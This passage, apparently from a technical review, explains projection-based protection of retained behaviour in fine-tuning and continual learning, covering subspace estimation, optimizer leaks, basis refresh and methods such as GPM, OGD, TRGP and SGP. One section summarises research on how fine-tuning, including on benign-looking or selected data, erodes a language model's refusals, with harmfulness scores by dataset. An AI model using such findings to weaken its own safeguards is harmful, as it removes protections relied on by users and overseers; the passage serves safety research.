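The count falls as Pythia models get larger, partly because subspaces agree less by chance in wider layers. Random subspaces would give a count of 32 in the smallest model and 4 in the largest. With the same correction as before, the number of exact repeats falls from about 30 to 18, a smaller drop than the one in the table.

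### Why other measurements show slow drift

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Ori*, concluded that gradient subspaces drift slowly and predictably. While pretraining a 60-million-parameter LLaMA model, they compared the top 8, 32 and 128 gradient directions at steps ten apart. After an initial phase, the overlap, measured as the average squared cosine of the principal angles, settled between 0.55 and 0.75, well above the level for random subspaces.

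Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. If half of the directions match exactly and the other half are perpendicular, the overlap is 0.5 and Thomas's distance is 71 percent of its maximum. The same two subspaces can therefore seem to agree substantially when measured by overlap and hardly at all when measured by distance.

Converting the units does not explain the whole difference, because Thomas's 39 of 128 directions correspond to an overlap of only 0.30. Much of the rest may come from the amount of data behind each gradient. With 64 minibatches averaged, Thomas's same-step distance of 0.55 corresponds to an overlap between 0.48 and 0.70, depending on how the angles are spread, which is close to the range Luo and colleagues found over ten steps of training. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but sampling error could account for much of the apparent drift.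 The drift measurement has no same-step comparison to show how much of it is sampling error.

Following the subspace can still be useful. Luo and colleagues' optimizer, Ori, adjusts its directions in small, frequent steps. In pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model, Ori closed up to 69.3 percent of the gap between earlier low-rank optimizers and ordinary Adam.

GaLore can also work well without finding the same directions each time, because it only needs to capture enough of the gradient. In a 1-billion-parameter run, Thomas found that 128 directions held 67 to 73 percent of the gradient's energy. A protected subspace with the same coverage would leave about 30 percent of the energy exposed. Keeping only the reproducible directions would expose even more, since the other directions also carry real signal.

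### A repeatability test

These results suggest a test to run before using a protected subspace:

1. Split the retained data into parts A, B and C. Keep each document or conversation whole, because tokens from the same text resemble each other.
2. Estimate a basis from A and another from B, using the same method and the same k.
3. Compute the singular values of U_AᵀU_B and count those close to 1. A direction at angle θ to the protected subspace keeps a share sin²θ of its energy unprotected, which is 2 percent for a cosine of 0.99 and 19 percent for 0.9.
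4. Measure how much of C's energy lies in the subspace estimated from A. For activations this is ‖U_AᵀR_C‖² / ‖R_C‖², where the columns of R_C are the activations from C.
5. Repeat with different values of k and different amounts of data, then build the final basis from all the retained data.

Both measurements should be compared with their values for random subspaces. In a d-dimensional space, a random k-dimensional subspace captures k/d of the energy on average, and the squared cosines between two such subspaces add up to about k²/d.

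If a subspace captures much more energy on A than on C, it has overfitted the sample, and more data will help more than a higher threshold. The energy on A can be misleading by itself. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) computed 200 gradients of the loss with respect to a layer's activations in three language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The top 128 directions held more than 99 percent of the gradients' energy, but a split-half test showed that the subspace was unstable at this sample size. Any 200 vectors span at most 200 dimensions, so their best 128 directions always hold at least 64 percent of the energy.

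If the energy captured on C is high but A and B disagree on some directions, the cutoff probably falls among directions of nearly equal strength. The subspace is usable, but it leaves some directions of similar strength unprotected. Moving the cutoff to a nearby gap in strength, if there is one, gives a more stable result.

A single energy figure can hide a rare behaviour, so C is worth measuring separately for each kind of behaviour that matters. The test can't reveal behaviour that is missing from the retained data.

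### Whether activation subspaces are more reliable

Thomas's result concerns the leading singular directions of minibatch gradients and doesn't directly apply to activation covariances. There are good reasons to expect the covariances to be more stable. A layer's gradient is the sum of δxᵀ over tokens, and the output errors δ partly cancel, so the sum can be small compared with its sampling noise. The covariance is the sum of xxᵀ, where no token's contribution along any direction is negative, so nothing cancels. A minibatch of 4,096 tokens also provides 4,096 activation vectors but only one gradient matrix.

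Experiments support part of this argument. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth compared the leading gradient directions from separate minibatches on two tasks. The input side, which lies in the span of the activations, was more reproducible than the output side in 98 of 126 settings on one task and 100 of 126 on the other. They did only one run per task, and their measurements are still of gradients.

Fang and colleagues used activations from different numbers of mathematical reasoning traces to estimate the free subspace, and compared each estimate with one from 4,096 traces. In most layers, the similarity levelled off beyond about 512 traces. Subspaces estimated from 64 to 512 traces preserved mathematical accuracy about equally well, but those from 32 traces did worse. The similarity scores should be compared with a baseline of about 0.34, which is what two random 702-dimensional subspaces of a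 2,048-dimensional space would score. Comparing estimates from separate halves of the data would be a stricter test.

The protection also extended to problems outside the sample. With a subspace built from one set of mathematics problems, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 84.2 percent on GSM8K before fine-tuning and 84.3 percent afterwards. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, which are less similar to the sample, its score fell from 65.9 to 63.6 percent.

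Activation covariances therefore seem to avoid much of the sampling problem, but they can still lack an eigenvalue gap. In the attention layers that Fang and colleagues examined, the 99 percent threshold kept an average of 1,346 directions, so the cut fell far into the tail, where neighbouring eigenvalues are likely to be close. The directions near the cut may then vary from sample to sample even if the total energy captured hardly changes. Updates can also still cause side effects through the energy outside the cut. This is a particular concern in fact editing, where many successive edits may use the same approximately free directions.

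## Keeping a projected update harmless over a whole training run

Even a well-estimated protected subspace limits side effects only if the weight updates stay out of it. Most training code projects the gradient and then passes it to an optimizer, which rescales it, mixes it with earlier gradients and may shrink the weights. Each of these operations can restore a component that projection removed. The directions that need protection can also change over many steps.

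### Adam's separate scales

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g,  v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

The step is −ηm/(√v + ε), where the average m is the momentum, √v is a running measure of how large each weight's gradient usually is, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The squaring and division act on each coordinate separately. Typical settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999.

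In the worked example from the start, the retained gradient is (1,1) and the projected gradient is (1,−1). If √v is (1, 0.5), Adam turns (1,−1) into (1,−2), whose dot product with (1,1) is −1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the step raises the retained output by 0.1.

With only two weights, the unequal scales must come from gradients that entered v before projection began, because every multiple of (1,−1) has entries of equal size. With three weights, fully projected gradients can cause the same problem, so starting with a fresh copy of Adam doesn't solve it. Suppose (1,1,1) is protected, and half of the projected gradients are (1,−1,0) and half are (0,1,−1). The middle weight has twice the average squared gradient of the other two, so Adam divides its update by a larger scale. Ignoring momentum, Adam turns (1,−1,0) into a multiple of (1.41,−1,0), which is not perpendicular to (1,1,1).

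Plain gradient descent keeps a projected update within the permitted directions, because using one learning rate for all parameters doesn't change the update's direction. Adding only momentum is also safe while the basis stays fixed, since any sum of permitted directions is also permitted.

Saha and Roy (2023), in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, ran into this problem when they moved from image classifiers trained with plain SGD to Atari games. They trained an agent on three games in turn, for 10 million steps each, and passed projected gradients to Adam. The agent forgot each game after moving to the next. Its total score, with each game scaled from 0 to 1, stayed near 1, about the same as under ordinary fine-tuning. They then projected Adam's output instead, and agents largely kept their scores on earlier games across a sequence of six.

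Projecting the output makes each step perpendicular again. Removing the component of (1,−2) along (1,1), for instance, leaves (1.5,−1.5). But the projected step can make the new task worse. Suppose the raw gradient is (3,1) and Adam divides its coordinates by 1 and 0.2, giving the direction (3,5). Projecting that direction in the same way gives (−1,1). At a learning rate of 0.1, the step is (0.1,−0.1), which raises the new-task loss by 0.2 to first order.

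Projecting both before and after Adam prevents this. The gradient (3,1) becomes (1,−1), Adam turns it into (1,−5), and the final projection gives (3,−3). The step now lowers the new-task loss by 0.6. In general, let P = I − UUᵀ and let D be the diagonal matrix of Adam's scales. Without momentum, the first-order change in the new-task loss is −η(Pg)ᵀD⁻¹(Pg), which is never positive.

### Old momentum, weight decay and rounding

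If m already has a component along a protected direction when projection starts, projecting later gradients does not cancel it. At β₁ = 0.9, the old component shrinks by a tenth at each step, so about 10 percent remains after 22 steps and 1 percent after 44. Without Adam's rescaling, it moves the weights by a total of nine times its initial size multiplied by the learning rate. The retained loss typically rises over the first few dozen steps and then levels off. Resetting m or projecting it once fixes this, but has to be repeated whenever the basis changes. Projecting the optimizer's output also removes the old component. The scales in v take longer to adjust. At β₂ = 0.999, 37 percent of the old value remains after 1,000 steps.

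AdamW's weight decay subtracts ηλθ from the weights θ at each step, separately from the gradient update, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. This shrinks a linear layer's output for retained inputs even if the gradient is perfectly projected. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay strength of 0.1, the output shrinks by about 10 percent over 10,000 steps. The symptom is a steady drift that continues even when the new task's gradient is close to zero. The simplest remedy is to turn weight decay off. Another is to add the decay term to the update before the final projection.

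Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning*, turned decay off and instead pulled the weights back towards their values at the start of each task. They trained a linear layer on top of frozen image and text encoders. After every projected AdamW step, they applied

W ← (1 − β)W + βW₀,

with β set to 0.1 or 0.2 depending on the model. If every step had the same length and direction, β = 0.1 would limit the total movement to nine steps' worth, however long training lasted. The pullback also shrinks any component that has leaked into the protected subspace.

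On one model, average forgetting in classification fell from 6.46 points under ordinary sequential training to 0.74. Ordinary training lacked both the projection and the pullback, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Liu and colleagues took one step per epoch and trained for ten epochs on each classification task. Under the same assumption of equal steps, the pullback alone would reduce the distance travelled by about 40 percent.

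Rounding can also break perpendicularity, which relies on changes to different weights cancelling out. Suppose the two weights are 100 and 1, and the projected step is (−0.1, 0.1). In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers near 100 are 0.5 apart, so the first change is lost to rounding. The second remains, so the retained output rises by about 0.1. Keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights and applying updates to it prevents such errors from building up.

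### Partial projection under Adam

Some methods leave more room for learning by removing only part of the protected component:

g̃ = g − αUUᵀg,

where the strength α lies between 0 and 1. Adam can undo this protection. Suppose the protected direction is a single weight whose gradient is usually about 4, and α is 0.5. The gradient entering Adam is then 2, but √v also settles at 2 instead of 4. The step is proportional to 2/2, the same as 4/4 without protection. In general, Adam's scale shrinks by a factor of 1 − α, which makes the step per unit of gradient 1/(1 − α) times as large. Full projection avoids this, because the gradient along the protected weight is exactly zero.

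Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, derived this formula and tested it on a 256-million-parameter language model. The step per unit of gradient along protected directions was 1.13 times its normal size at α = 0.1, 2.14 times at 0.5 and 5.38 times at 0.8, compared with 1.11, 2 and 5 from the formula. The formula is approximate unless the protected direction lies along a single coordinate.

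To fix this, they use the projected gradient for m and the raw gradient for v. They tested the fix by setting α = 0.5 and training the model on eight kinds of text in turn, including encyclopedia articles, news and financial text. They measured forgetting as how far performance on earlier kinds of text fell, on average, from the model's best result on each.

| | Raw gradient in v | Projected gradient in v |
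|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient in m | 12.6 | 12.1 |
| Projected gradient in m | 9.1 | 11.0 |

The usual practice of using the projected gradient for both averages reduced forgetting by 1.6 units. Using it only for m reduced forgetting by 3.5 units.

The value of 12.1 does not fit the explanation, because using the projected gradient only for v should enlarge steps along protected directions and make forgetting worse than with no protection. Another table in the same paper gives 13.4 for this setting, which does fit, but the two values differ by far more than the reported spread of 0.3.

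Hu and colleagues also tested using the projected gradient for both averages while multiplying the values entering v by about 4.3, which brought the step size along protected directions close to normal. Forgetting fell from 11.0 to 9.4. As the formula is written, the factor applies to all of v, so it roughly halves the learning rate for every weight, which can reduce forgetting on its own. But their measure of adaptation after 500 steps did not change, which counts against the lower learning rate as the explanation.

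Two other results suggest that Adam's scales are only part of the explanation. SGD with momentum has no v, yet Hu and colleagues' method still reduced forgetting by 0.9 units relative to ordinary projection, compared with 1.9 units under Adam. And when they projected the stored averages m and v, forgetting fell to 8.4, even though shrinking v should have enlarged the protected steps. That version also removes old momentum, which may help explain the result, but it adapted more slowly to new text. They describe the enlarged steps as one contributing mechanism.

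### When tasks overlap heavily

Both remedies can fail when much of the new gradient lies in the protected subspace. Hu and colleagues built a harder sequence in which a median of 52 percent of the gradient's energy lay in that subspace. In their ordinary sequences, the share exceeded 50 percent in only 2.6 percent of measurements.

| Protection in the high-overlap sequence | Forgetting |
|---|---|
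| None | 13.2 |
| Fixed strength, projected gradient in m and v | 12.6 |
| Fixed strength, raw gradient in v | 14.1 |
| Adaptive strength, projected gradient in m and v | 10.8 |
| Adaptive strength, raw gradient in v | 9.4 |

Two projection methods from continual learning, Adam-NSCL and FOPNG, scored 12.5 and 12.8, barely better than no protection. Using the raw gradient in v at a fixed strength was worse than no protection. The adaptive version sets α = 0.5(1 − s), where s is a running average of the gradient's energy in the protected subspace, so protection weakens as the overlap grows. This change accounted for most of the improvement.

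Another of their experiments suggests why weaker protection reduces forgetting. They increased the overlap by mixing text from the old domain into the new training data. Without mixing, unprotected training had a forgetting score of 12.6. When 80 percent of the data came from the old domain, its score fell to 6.9, but fixed-strength projection scored 13.1. Much of the gradient along the protected directions probably helped maintain performance on the old text, and projection removed part of it. Adam is therefore not the only cause of the failure at high overlap.

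The largest model tested was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, trained with LoRA. Forgetting was 21.9 without protection, 13.2 with ordinary projection and 10.5 with the raw gradient in v. The method requires the boundaries between tasks to be given or detected. The experiments did not cover optimizers such as K-FAC or Lion, which uses only the signs of its momentum-averaged gradient.

Computing v from the raw gradient also doesn't restore exact perpendicularity, because the optimizer still scales each weight separately. Strict protection requires projecting the optimizer's output.

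### Curvature along the path

The retained outputs can change even if every step is exactly perpendicular to the protected subspace. Suppose a retained output is a + b², where a and b are two weights that both start at zero. The gradient of the output is (1, 2b), which is (1, 0) at the start, so moving along b looks safe. The first step of 0.1 along b changes the output by 0.01, but the tenth changes it by 0.19, and the ten steps together change it by 1.0.

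Smaller steps do not help if the basis stays the same. Twenty steps of 0.05 also bring b to 1 and change the output by 1.0, because the basis still contains only (1,0) although the gradient at b = 1 is (1,2). This problem shows up as a change in retained outputs that starts slowly and speeds up, even though the weights have not moved along the protected directions.

This problem affects bases made from output gradients, loss gradients or curvature, because these depend on the current weights. Protecting a layer's inputs works for steps of any size as long as the basis covers all the retained inputs. If the basis leaves out some weak directions, the outputs of early layers can change slightly. Later layers then receive different inputs, and their bases gradually go out of date.

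### The argument that drift is inevitable

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use curvature to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a language model's refusals. They take the protected subspace to be the span of the Fisher matrix's top eigenvectors, measured on examples of the behaviour to be kept. Let P be the projector onto this subspace, g the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and H the Hessian of that loss. Their theory assumes three conditions:

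- Low-rank sensitivity: a few Fisher eigenvalues are large, and the rest add up to almost nothing.
- Initial orthogonality: Pg is close to zero, so fine-tuning starts out almost perpendicular to the protected subspace.
- Curvature coupling: PHg, weighted by the square root of the Fisher matrix, has a length of at least γ, which is greater than zero. The gradient therefore turns towards the protected subspace as the weights move.

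They analyse gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. After a short time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−tg + ½t²Hg.

The first term has almost no component in the protected subspace, so the drift into it comes from the second term and grows as t². Near a minimum of the retained loss, the harm grows as the square of the drift, and therefore as t⁴. Doubling the training time would then multiply the harm by 16. The damage could therefore go unnoticed at first and then seem sudden.

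For example, suppose the fine-tuning loss is −b − ab, the retained loss is ½a², and both weights start at zero. The fine-tuning gradient is initially (0,−1), which is perpendicular to the protected direction a. But as b increases, fine-tuning starts to increase a too. After a small training time t, b is about t and a is about ½t², so the retained loss is about t⁴/8. It rises from 0.0000125 at t = 0.1 to 0.0002 at t = 0.2.

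The general proof has a gap because its lower bound on the harm includes an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The bound can therefore be negative in the early phase it is meant to describe. Growth as t⁴ is still plausible, because if the retained outputs do not change to first order, they change in proportion to t², and a loss at its minimum rises as the square of that change. But the outputs' own curvature also contributes at order t² and could partly cancel the drift, so the proof does not establish how large the harm must be.

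The theorem also describes training without projection, where the gradient starts out perpendicular but nothing keeps later steps perpendicular. If training removes the final update's component in a fixed subspace at every step, the total weight change has no component in that subspace, however strong the coupling. In the example, projection removes every change to a, so the retained loss stays at zero. The theorem therefore does not show that projление at every step gives only temporary protection, although Springer and colleagues draw that conclusion about projecting updates into null spaces.

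A fixed basis can still fail if the directions that matter change. This can happen without curvature coupling for the output a + b², because the fine-tuning gradient can point along b throughout. Springer and colleagues use the Davis-Kahan theorem to show that the protected subspace rotates by an amount at most proportional to the distance the weights have moved. They use this bound to argue that rotation need not cancel the drift, but do not use it to calculate the damage under projection.

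Their experiments test only part of the theory. To check for low-rank sensitivity, they computed gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers per layer and formed a Fisher matrix from the results. Its eigenvalues fell sharply, but some of that drop is automatic because a matrix built from 100 gradients has a rank of at most 100.

They then fine-tuned two small language models on seven datasets and measured how strongly each finished update overlapped with the Fisher matrix. A judge model rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how harmful the answers to 520 harmful requests were. The results below are for full fine-tuning of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

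| Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 1.11 |
| School-level mathematics | 1.38 |
| Random general instructions | 1.76 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 |
| General instructions selected to weaken refusals | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 |
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 4.51 |

The overlap score was clearly higher for the two bad-advice datasets and the openly harmful one than for the benign ones. It did not separate the selected general instructions from the benign data, although those instructions did about as much damage as the bad advice. The score also grows with the square of the update's length, so it may partly reflect how far the weights moved. With LoRA, overlap did not clearly track harmfulness. Degradation was not inevitable in practice, since two LoRA runs on benign data left the Llama model's harmfulness essentially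 unchanged at 1.10.

None of these experiments measured curvature coupling, which Springer and colleagues say takes too much compute to calculate, or tested whether harm grows as t⁴. They support a link between overlap and damage in full fine-tuning, but not the proposed explanation of how the overlap arises.

### Refreshing the basis

The remedy for a basis that has gone out of date is to measure it again at the current weights. In the example with output a + b², suppose the new task always pushes along b, and each step is 0.1 times the projected direction. After ten steps the results are:

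| Basis measured again | Final b | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Once, after five steps | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Before every step | 0.66 | 0.05 |

Refreshing slows progress along b, but the shorter distance accounts for less than half of the protection. Without a refresh, moving b to 0.66 would still change the output by 0.44. With a refresh before every step, smaller steps help because the remaining change in output over a given distance shrinks roughly in proportion to the step size.

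The added computation depends mainly on how many retained examples each refresh uses. If training uses batches of 64 examples, and a refresh every 100 steps computes gradients for 640 retained examples of similar length, the refreshes add about 10 percent to the computation. A basis made from activations adds closer to 3 percent, because it needs only the forward pass. Decomposing the matrix takes further computation. Hu and colleagues report a total overhead below 2 percent with a decomposition every ten steps, but they kept only about four directions per group of parameters and took them from a buffer of recent gradients.

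A refresh needs access to retained data, which many continual-learning methods are designed to avoid needing. It also preserves the model as it is at that point, including any damage already done. In the example, a refresh after five steps leaves the earlier change of 0.25 in place. Correcting that change requires training on the retained data or returning to an earlier checkpoint.

Using the same retained examples each time the basis is refreshed makes it easier to tell real changes in the basis from sampling error. Checking whether the protection works requires a separate set of examples. After a refresh, the momentum may still have a component along newly protected directions, so it needs to be projected again.

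### What to log during training

The following measurements help to locate a leak:

- The share of each weight change's energy that lies in the protected subspace, ‖UᵀΔθ‖² / ‖Δθ‖², calculated from the stored weights before and after the step. With full projection it should be close to zero. If the projected gradient passes this test but the weight change does not, the likely causes are the optimizer, weight decay or rounding.
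- The total movement along the protected directions since the start, ‖Uᵀ(θ − θ₀)‖. This reveals small errors that keep adding up in the same direction.
- The change in outputs on retained examples that were not used to build the basis, always compared with the original model. If it grows while the total protected movement stays near zero, the basis is out of date or incomplete.
- The share of energy in newly measured retained gradients or activations that the current basis captures. A fall since the last refresh suggests that the basis is out of date. A low value immediately after a refresh suggests that it has too few directions or too little data behind it.
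- The share of the new task's raw gradient that lies in the protected subspace. A high value means that projection is removing much of the gradient, including any part that would have helped the old behaviour.

Total movement is meaningful only for a fixed basis, so after each refresh it should be measured from the weights at that point. It makes more sense to refresh the basis after the weights have moved a certain distance than after a fixed number of steps, because the distance limits how far the protected directions can have turned. If the retained outputs keep changing despite frequent refreshes and a basis that captures nearly all the energy, the next step is to lower the learning rate.

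## Learning tasks in sequence without losing earlier ones

Projection is harder to use in continual learning than for a single update, because the protected subspace has to grow with every task. Image classifiers have learned up to 20 tasks this way with almost no forgetting. But each task leaves fewer directions for the next task's updates, and when tasks use the same inputs, training on a later task cannot improve the weights they share.

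### A run over several tasks

Gradient Projection Memory (GPM), which Saha and colleagues published in 2021, repeats a short cycle:

1. Train on the first task without any constraint.
2. Build the basis U for each layer from its activations on 100 to 300 training examples.
3. Train on the next task with projected gradients.
4. Extend U with the strongest new directions in that task's activations, until the old and new directions together reach the energy threshold.
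5. Discard the activations and return to step 3.

Saha and colleagues ran this cycle on ten tasks made from MNIST, each with the pixels scrambled in its own fixed order. The network's first layer, which has 784 inputs, gained 81 protected directions after the first task, 71 after the second and 31 after the tenth, for a total of 543 across all ten tasks.

This decline could occur even if the tasks had little in common, because a random new subspace overlaps more with the protected subspace as the protected subspace grows. If every task needed 81 directions and the additions shrank in proportion to the number of unprotected directions left, the tenth task would add about 30 directions and the total would be about 520.

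### From stored gradients to stored activations

Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD), which Farajtabar and colleagues introduced in 2019, follows the same cycle but stores output gradients instead of activations. They tested it on a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, using three sequences of five MNIST tasks. They scrambled the pixels in one sequence, rotated the digits by 0 to 40 degrees in another, and gave each task in the third two of the ten digits and its own output layer.

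They compared OGD with two other methods. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to weights that the Fisher matrix marks as important. A-GEM keeps some old examples and computes their average loss gradient. If the new gradient points against this average, A-GEM removes the conflicting part. The table gives the average accuracy over all five tasks at the end of training.

| Method | Scrambled pixels | Rotated digits | Two digits per task |
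|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 79.6% | 83.4% | 94.3% |
| EWC | 80.6% | 83.5% | 94.8% |
| A-GEM | 89.4% | 87.3% | 93.5% |
| OGD | 88.4% | 88.3% | 98.8% |
| Training that keeps all earlier data | 91.1% | 93.1% | 99.1% |

OGD helped most on the oldest tasks. On the scrambled-pixel tasks, final accuracy on the first task was 79.5 percent with OGD and 60.6 percent with plain SGD, while accuracy on the last task was 92.4 percent for both. All the methods did badly when the tasks differed more, for example when the digits in the second task were rotated by more than 90 degrees.

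OGD and A-GEM had the same limit of 200 stored items, but OGD's items took far more memory. OGD stores gradients, which have about 90,000 entries each for this network, while A-GEM stores MNIST images, which have 784 pixels each. OGD's storage also grows with every task.

Storing activations solves much of this problem. Orthogonal Weight Modification (OWM), from 2018, kept updates perpendicular to old inputs but recalculated its projector at every training step. GPM needs only one decomposition per layer after each task. Adam-NSCL, also from 2021, finds the free directions from the covariance of old activations.

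Saha and colleagues compared GPM with earlier methods on four task sequences: scrambled digits, CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs) split into ten tasks, miniImageNet (100 classes of larger photographs) split into 20, and a series of five datasets of objects, digits, letters and clothing. In every sequence except scrambled digits, each task had its own output layer, and each test image was labeled with the task it came from.

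| Method | Scrambled digits | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet | Five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGD | 82.6% | – | – | – |
| OWM | 90.7% | 50.9% | – | – |
| EWC | 90.0% | 68.8% | 52.0% | 88.6% |
| A-GEM | 83.6% | 64.0% | 57.2% | 84.0% |
| Replay of stored examples | 87.2% | 71.7% | 58.9% | 88.3% |
| HAT (a learned mask over neurons for each task) | – | 72.1% | 59.8% | 91.3% |
| GPM | 93.9% | 72.5% | 60.4% | 91.2% |
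| Training on all tasks at once | 96.7% | 79.6% | 69.5% | 91.5% |

On scrambled digits, GPM used about 400 times less memory than OGD and finished training in 245 seconds, compared with OGD's 1,658. OWM forgot least there, losing about 1 percentage point of accuracy per old task compared with GPM's 3, but it learned the tasks less well. On CIFAR-100, where the network is convolutional, OWM lost 30 points per old task.

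GPM lost almost no accuracy on earlier tasks in CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet, but its final accuracy was 7 and 9 points lower, respectively, than training on all tasks at once. Forgetting was too small to explain those gaps, so GPM must have learned the tasks less well in the first place because its updates were restricted.

### Running out of free directions

Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs and each task adds 300 protected directions. After 13 tasks the protected subspace has 3,900 dimensions, which leaves 196 free. The layer can still learn a little from the fourteenth task, but it can't protect another 300 directions. If the additions instead shrink in proportion to the number of free directions, as they roughly did for scrambled digits, about 1,520 directions are still free after 13 tasks.

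The number of directions added per task does not always shrink. On CIFAR-100, one layer with 1,024 inputs gained 80 directions after the first task and 86 after the tenth, partly because Saha and colleagues raised the energy threshold from 97 to 99.7 percent over the sequence. By the end, one convolutional layer had only 39 of its 512 input directions left for learning new tasks.

Dissimilar tasks use up the free dimensions fastest. After the network had trained on the five separate datasets, GPM's bases had reached 78 percent of their maximum size. Saha and colleagues conclude that a network of fixed size cannot learn hundreds of such tasks this way.

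Memory use is a smaller problem than running out of free directions. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) points out that a method can store a basis for the free directions instead of the protected ones, so storage shrinks as tasks accumulate. In the example above, the method would store 196 directions instead of 3,900. New tasks would still have only those 196 directions available, and freeing more requires a wider network or weaker protection.

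### When tasks share inputs

Projection can also block learning even when many directions are free. In a simple example from *TRGP* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2022), the second task has the same labels as the first, but the sign of every input is flipped. The two sets of inputs span the same subspace, so the new gradient lies entirely inside the protected subspace and projection removes all of it.

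For example, a linear model with weights (0.5, 0.5) exactly fits an old task with input (1,1) and target 1. The new task has input (−1,−1) and the same target. The model outputs −1, so the error is −2, and the gradient of half the squared error is −2 × (−1,−1) = (2,2). This is a multiple of the protected direction (1,1), so the projected gradient is zero and the error stays at −2 however long training lasts.

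No linear model can fit both tasks here, so when projection protects the old task, it keeps the model from fitting the new one. A nonlinear model could fit both, for example by computing half the absolute value of the sum of the inputs. But if projection freezes the first layer's response to (1,1), it also freezes the response to (−1,−1), so that layer cannot learn a new feature for the second task.

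Projection also blocks changes that would help both tasks. Suppose the correct output for (1,1) is 1, but training on a few noisy examples from the first task left the output at 0.9. Even if the second task contains thousands of accurate examples of the same input, their gradients all lie along (1,1), so projection removes them and the output stays at 0.9 for both tasks.

### What exact projection guarantees

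In linear regression, projection with an exact basis prevents forgetting completely, as explained earlier. Learning the new task as well requires assuming that some single set of weights minimises the loss of every task. *The Ideal Continual Learner* proves that, under this assumption, minimising each task's loss only over weights that solve all earlier tasks solves every task optimally. When the method reaches task t, its weights already solve the earlier tasks. The shared solution also solves them, so both sets of weights give the same predictions on the old inputs, and their difference is perpendicular to every old input. Projected steps can therefore reach a solution to the new task while still solving the old ones.

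The sign-flipping example violates this assumption. The old task requires w·(1,1) = 1 and the new one requires w·(1,1) = −1. These are parallel lines, and projection keeps the weights on the first, so they cannot reach the second. The paper describes this kind of failure in general form and calls a method that fails this way "obsessed with the past."

The paper also shows that OWM, GPM and Adam-NSCL take the same projected step in linear regression and differ mainly in how they approximate and store the projector. An approximate projector gives only an approximate guarantee against forgetting. Abbana Bennani and colleagues extend the guarantee beyond linear models to very wide networks, but their result is less accurate for networks of ordinary width, especially over many tasks.

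### Reusing old weights and softening the projection

Lin and colleagues' method, Trust Region Gradient Projection (TRGP), keeps the projection but lets a new task reuse the protected part of the weights in a modified form. In each layer, it measures how much of the new gradient lies in the input subspace of each old task. It selects the one or two old tasks with the largest overlap. If B is a basis for the input subspace of a selected task, the new task uses the weights

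W + WB(Q − I)Bᵀ,

where Q is a small square matrix that training adjusts along with W. The projection still protects W itself, so old tasks keep their weights. In the sign-flipping example, Q is a single number, and setting it to −1 reverses the output and solves the new task.

Because Q belongs to one task, the network has to be told which task an input comes from. This information gives TRGP a real advantage on scrambled digits, where Saha and colleagues tested GPM without it, so TRGP's 96.3 percent accuracy and GPM's 93.9 percent are not directly comparable. On CIFAR-100, where both methods are given the task, TRGP raised accuracy from 72.5 to 74.5 percent. On the five datasets it reached 93.6 percent, above the 91.5 percent from training on all of them at once.

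Choosing related tasks separately for each layer raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 74.5 percent, from 73.3 percent when all layers had to reuse the same old tasks. When the network learned clothing images in the five-dataset sequence, the method selected the handwritten digits or the letters for most layers instead of the colour photographs. Like the clothing images, the digits and letters are simple greyscale shapes.

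Saha and Roy took a simpler approach in scaled gradient projection (SGP), which weakens protection along the less important directions. If the protected directions have singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, SGP gives direction i the importance

λᵢ = (α + 1)σᵢ / (ασᵢ + σ₁)

and keeps a share 1 − λᵢ of the new gradient along it. The strongest direction has an importance of 1, so SGP blocks it completely. For singular values of 10, 5 and 3, setting α to 1 keeps 0, 33 and 54 percent of the gradient along the three directions. Setting α to 10 keeps 0, 8 and 18 percent. As α grows, SGP approaches GPM.

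A direction's importance adds up over tasks until it reaches 1, so directions that many tasks use gradually become fixed. After 20 miniImageNet tasks, SGP fully blocked about 18 percent of the stored directions in the last layer before the classifier, while GPM would have blocked all of them.

The table gives Saha and Roy's comparison of the three methods. Training times are relative to GPM, and each is the highest they found on any sequence.

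| Method | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 72.5% | 60.4% | 1 |
| TRGP | 74.5% | 60.9% | 1.78 |
| SGP | 76.1% | 62.8% | 1.17 |

Lin and colleagues reported a slightly higher miniImageNet score for TRGP, 61.8 percent. SGP needed 0.1 percent more memory than GPM, while TRGP needed up to ten times as much because it stores a Q matrix for each layer and task.

SGP's advantage comes from learning new tasks better. Right after training on each task, its accuracy was about 5 points higher than GPM's on CIFAR-100 and 4 points higher on miniImageNet. It then forgot slightly more than GPM, which reduced the final advantage to 3.6 and 2.4 points. SGP also did better in reinforcement learning, collecting 12 percent more total reward than GPM on the sequence of six Atari games, where both methods projected the output of Adam.

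### Pretrained models

The networks in these comparisons were small and started from random weights. A pretrained model already has general abilities to protect before the first task, and the data it learned them from are often unavailable.

Cheng and colleagues tested their method, Continuous Subspace Optimization (CoSO), on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. CoSO removes the part of each gradient that lies in the subspace of gradients from earlier tasks, then applies GaLore's low-rank update to the rest. The update stays perpendicular to that subspace because Adam works only within the directions CoSO has chosen.

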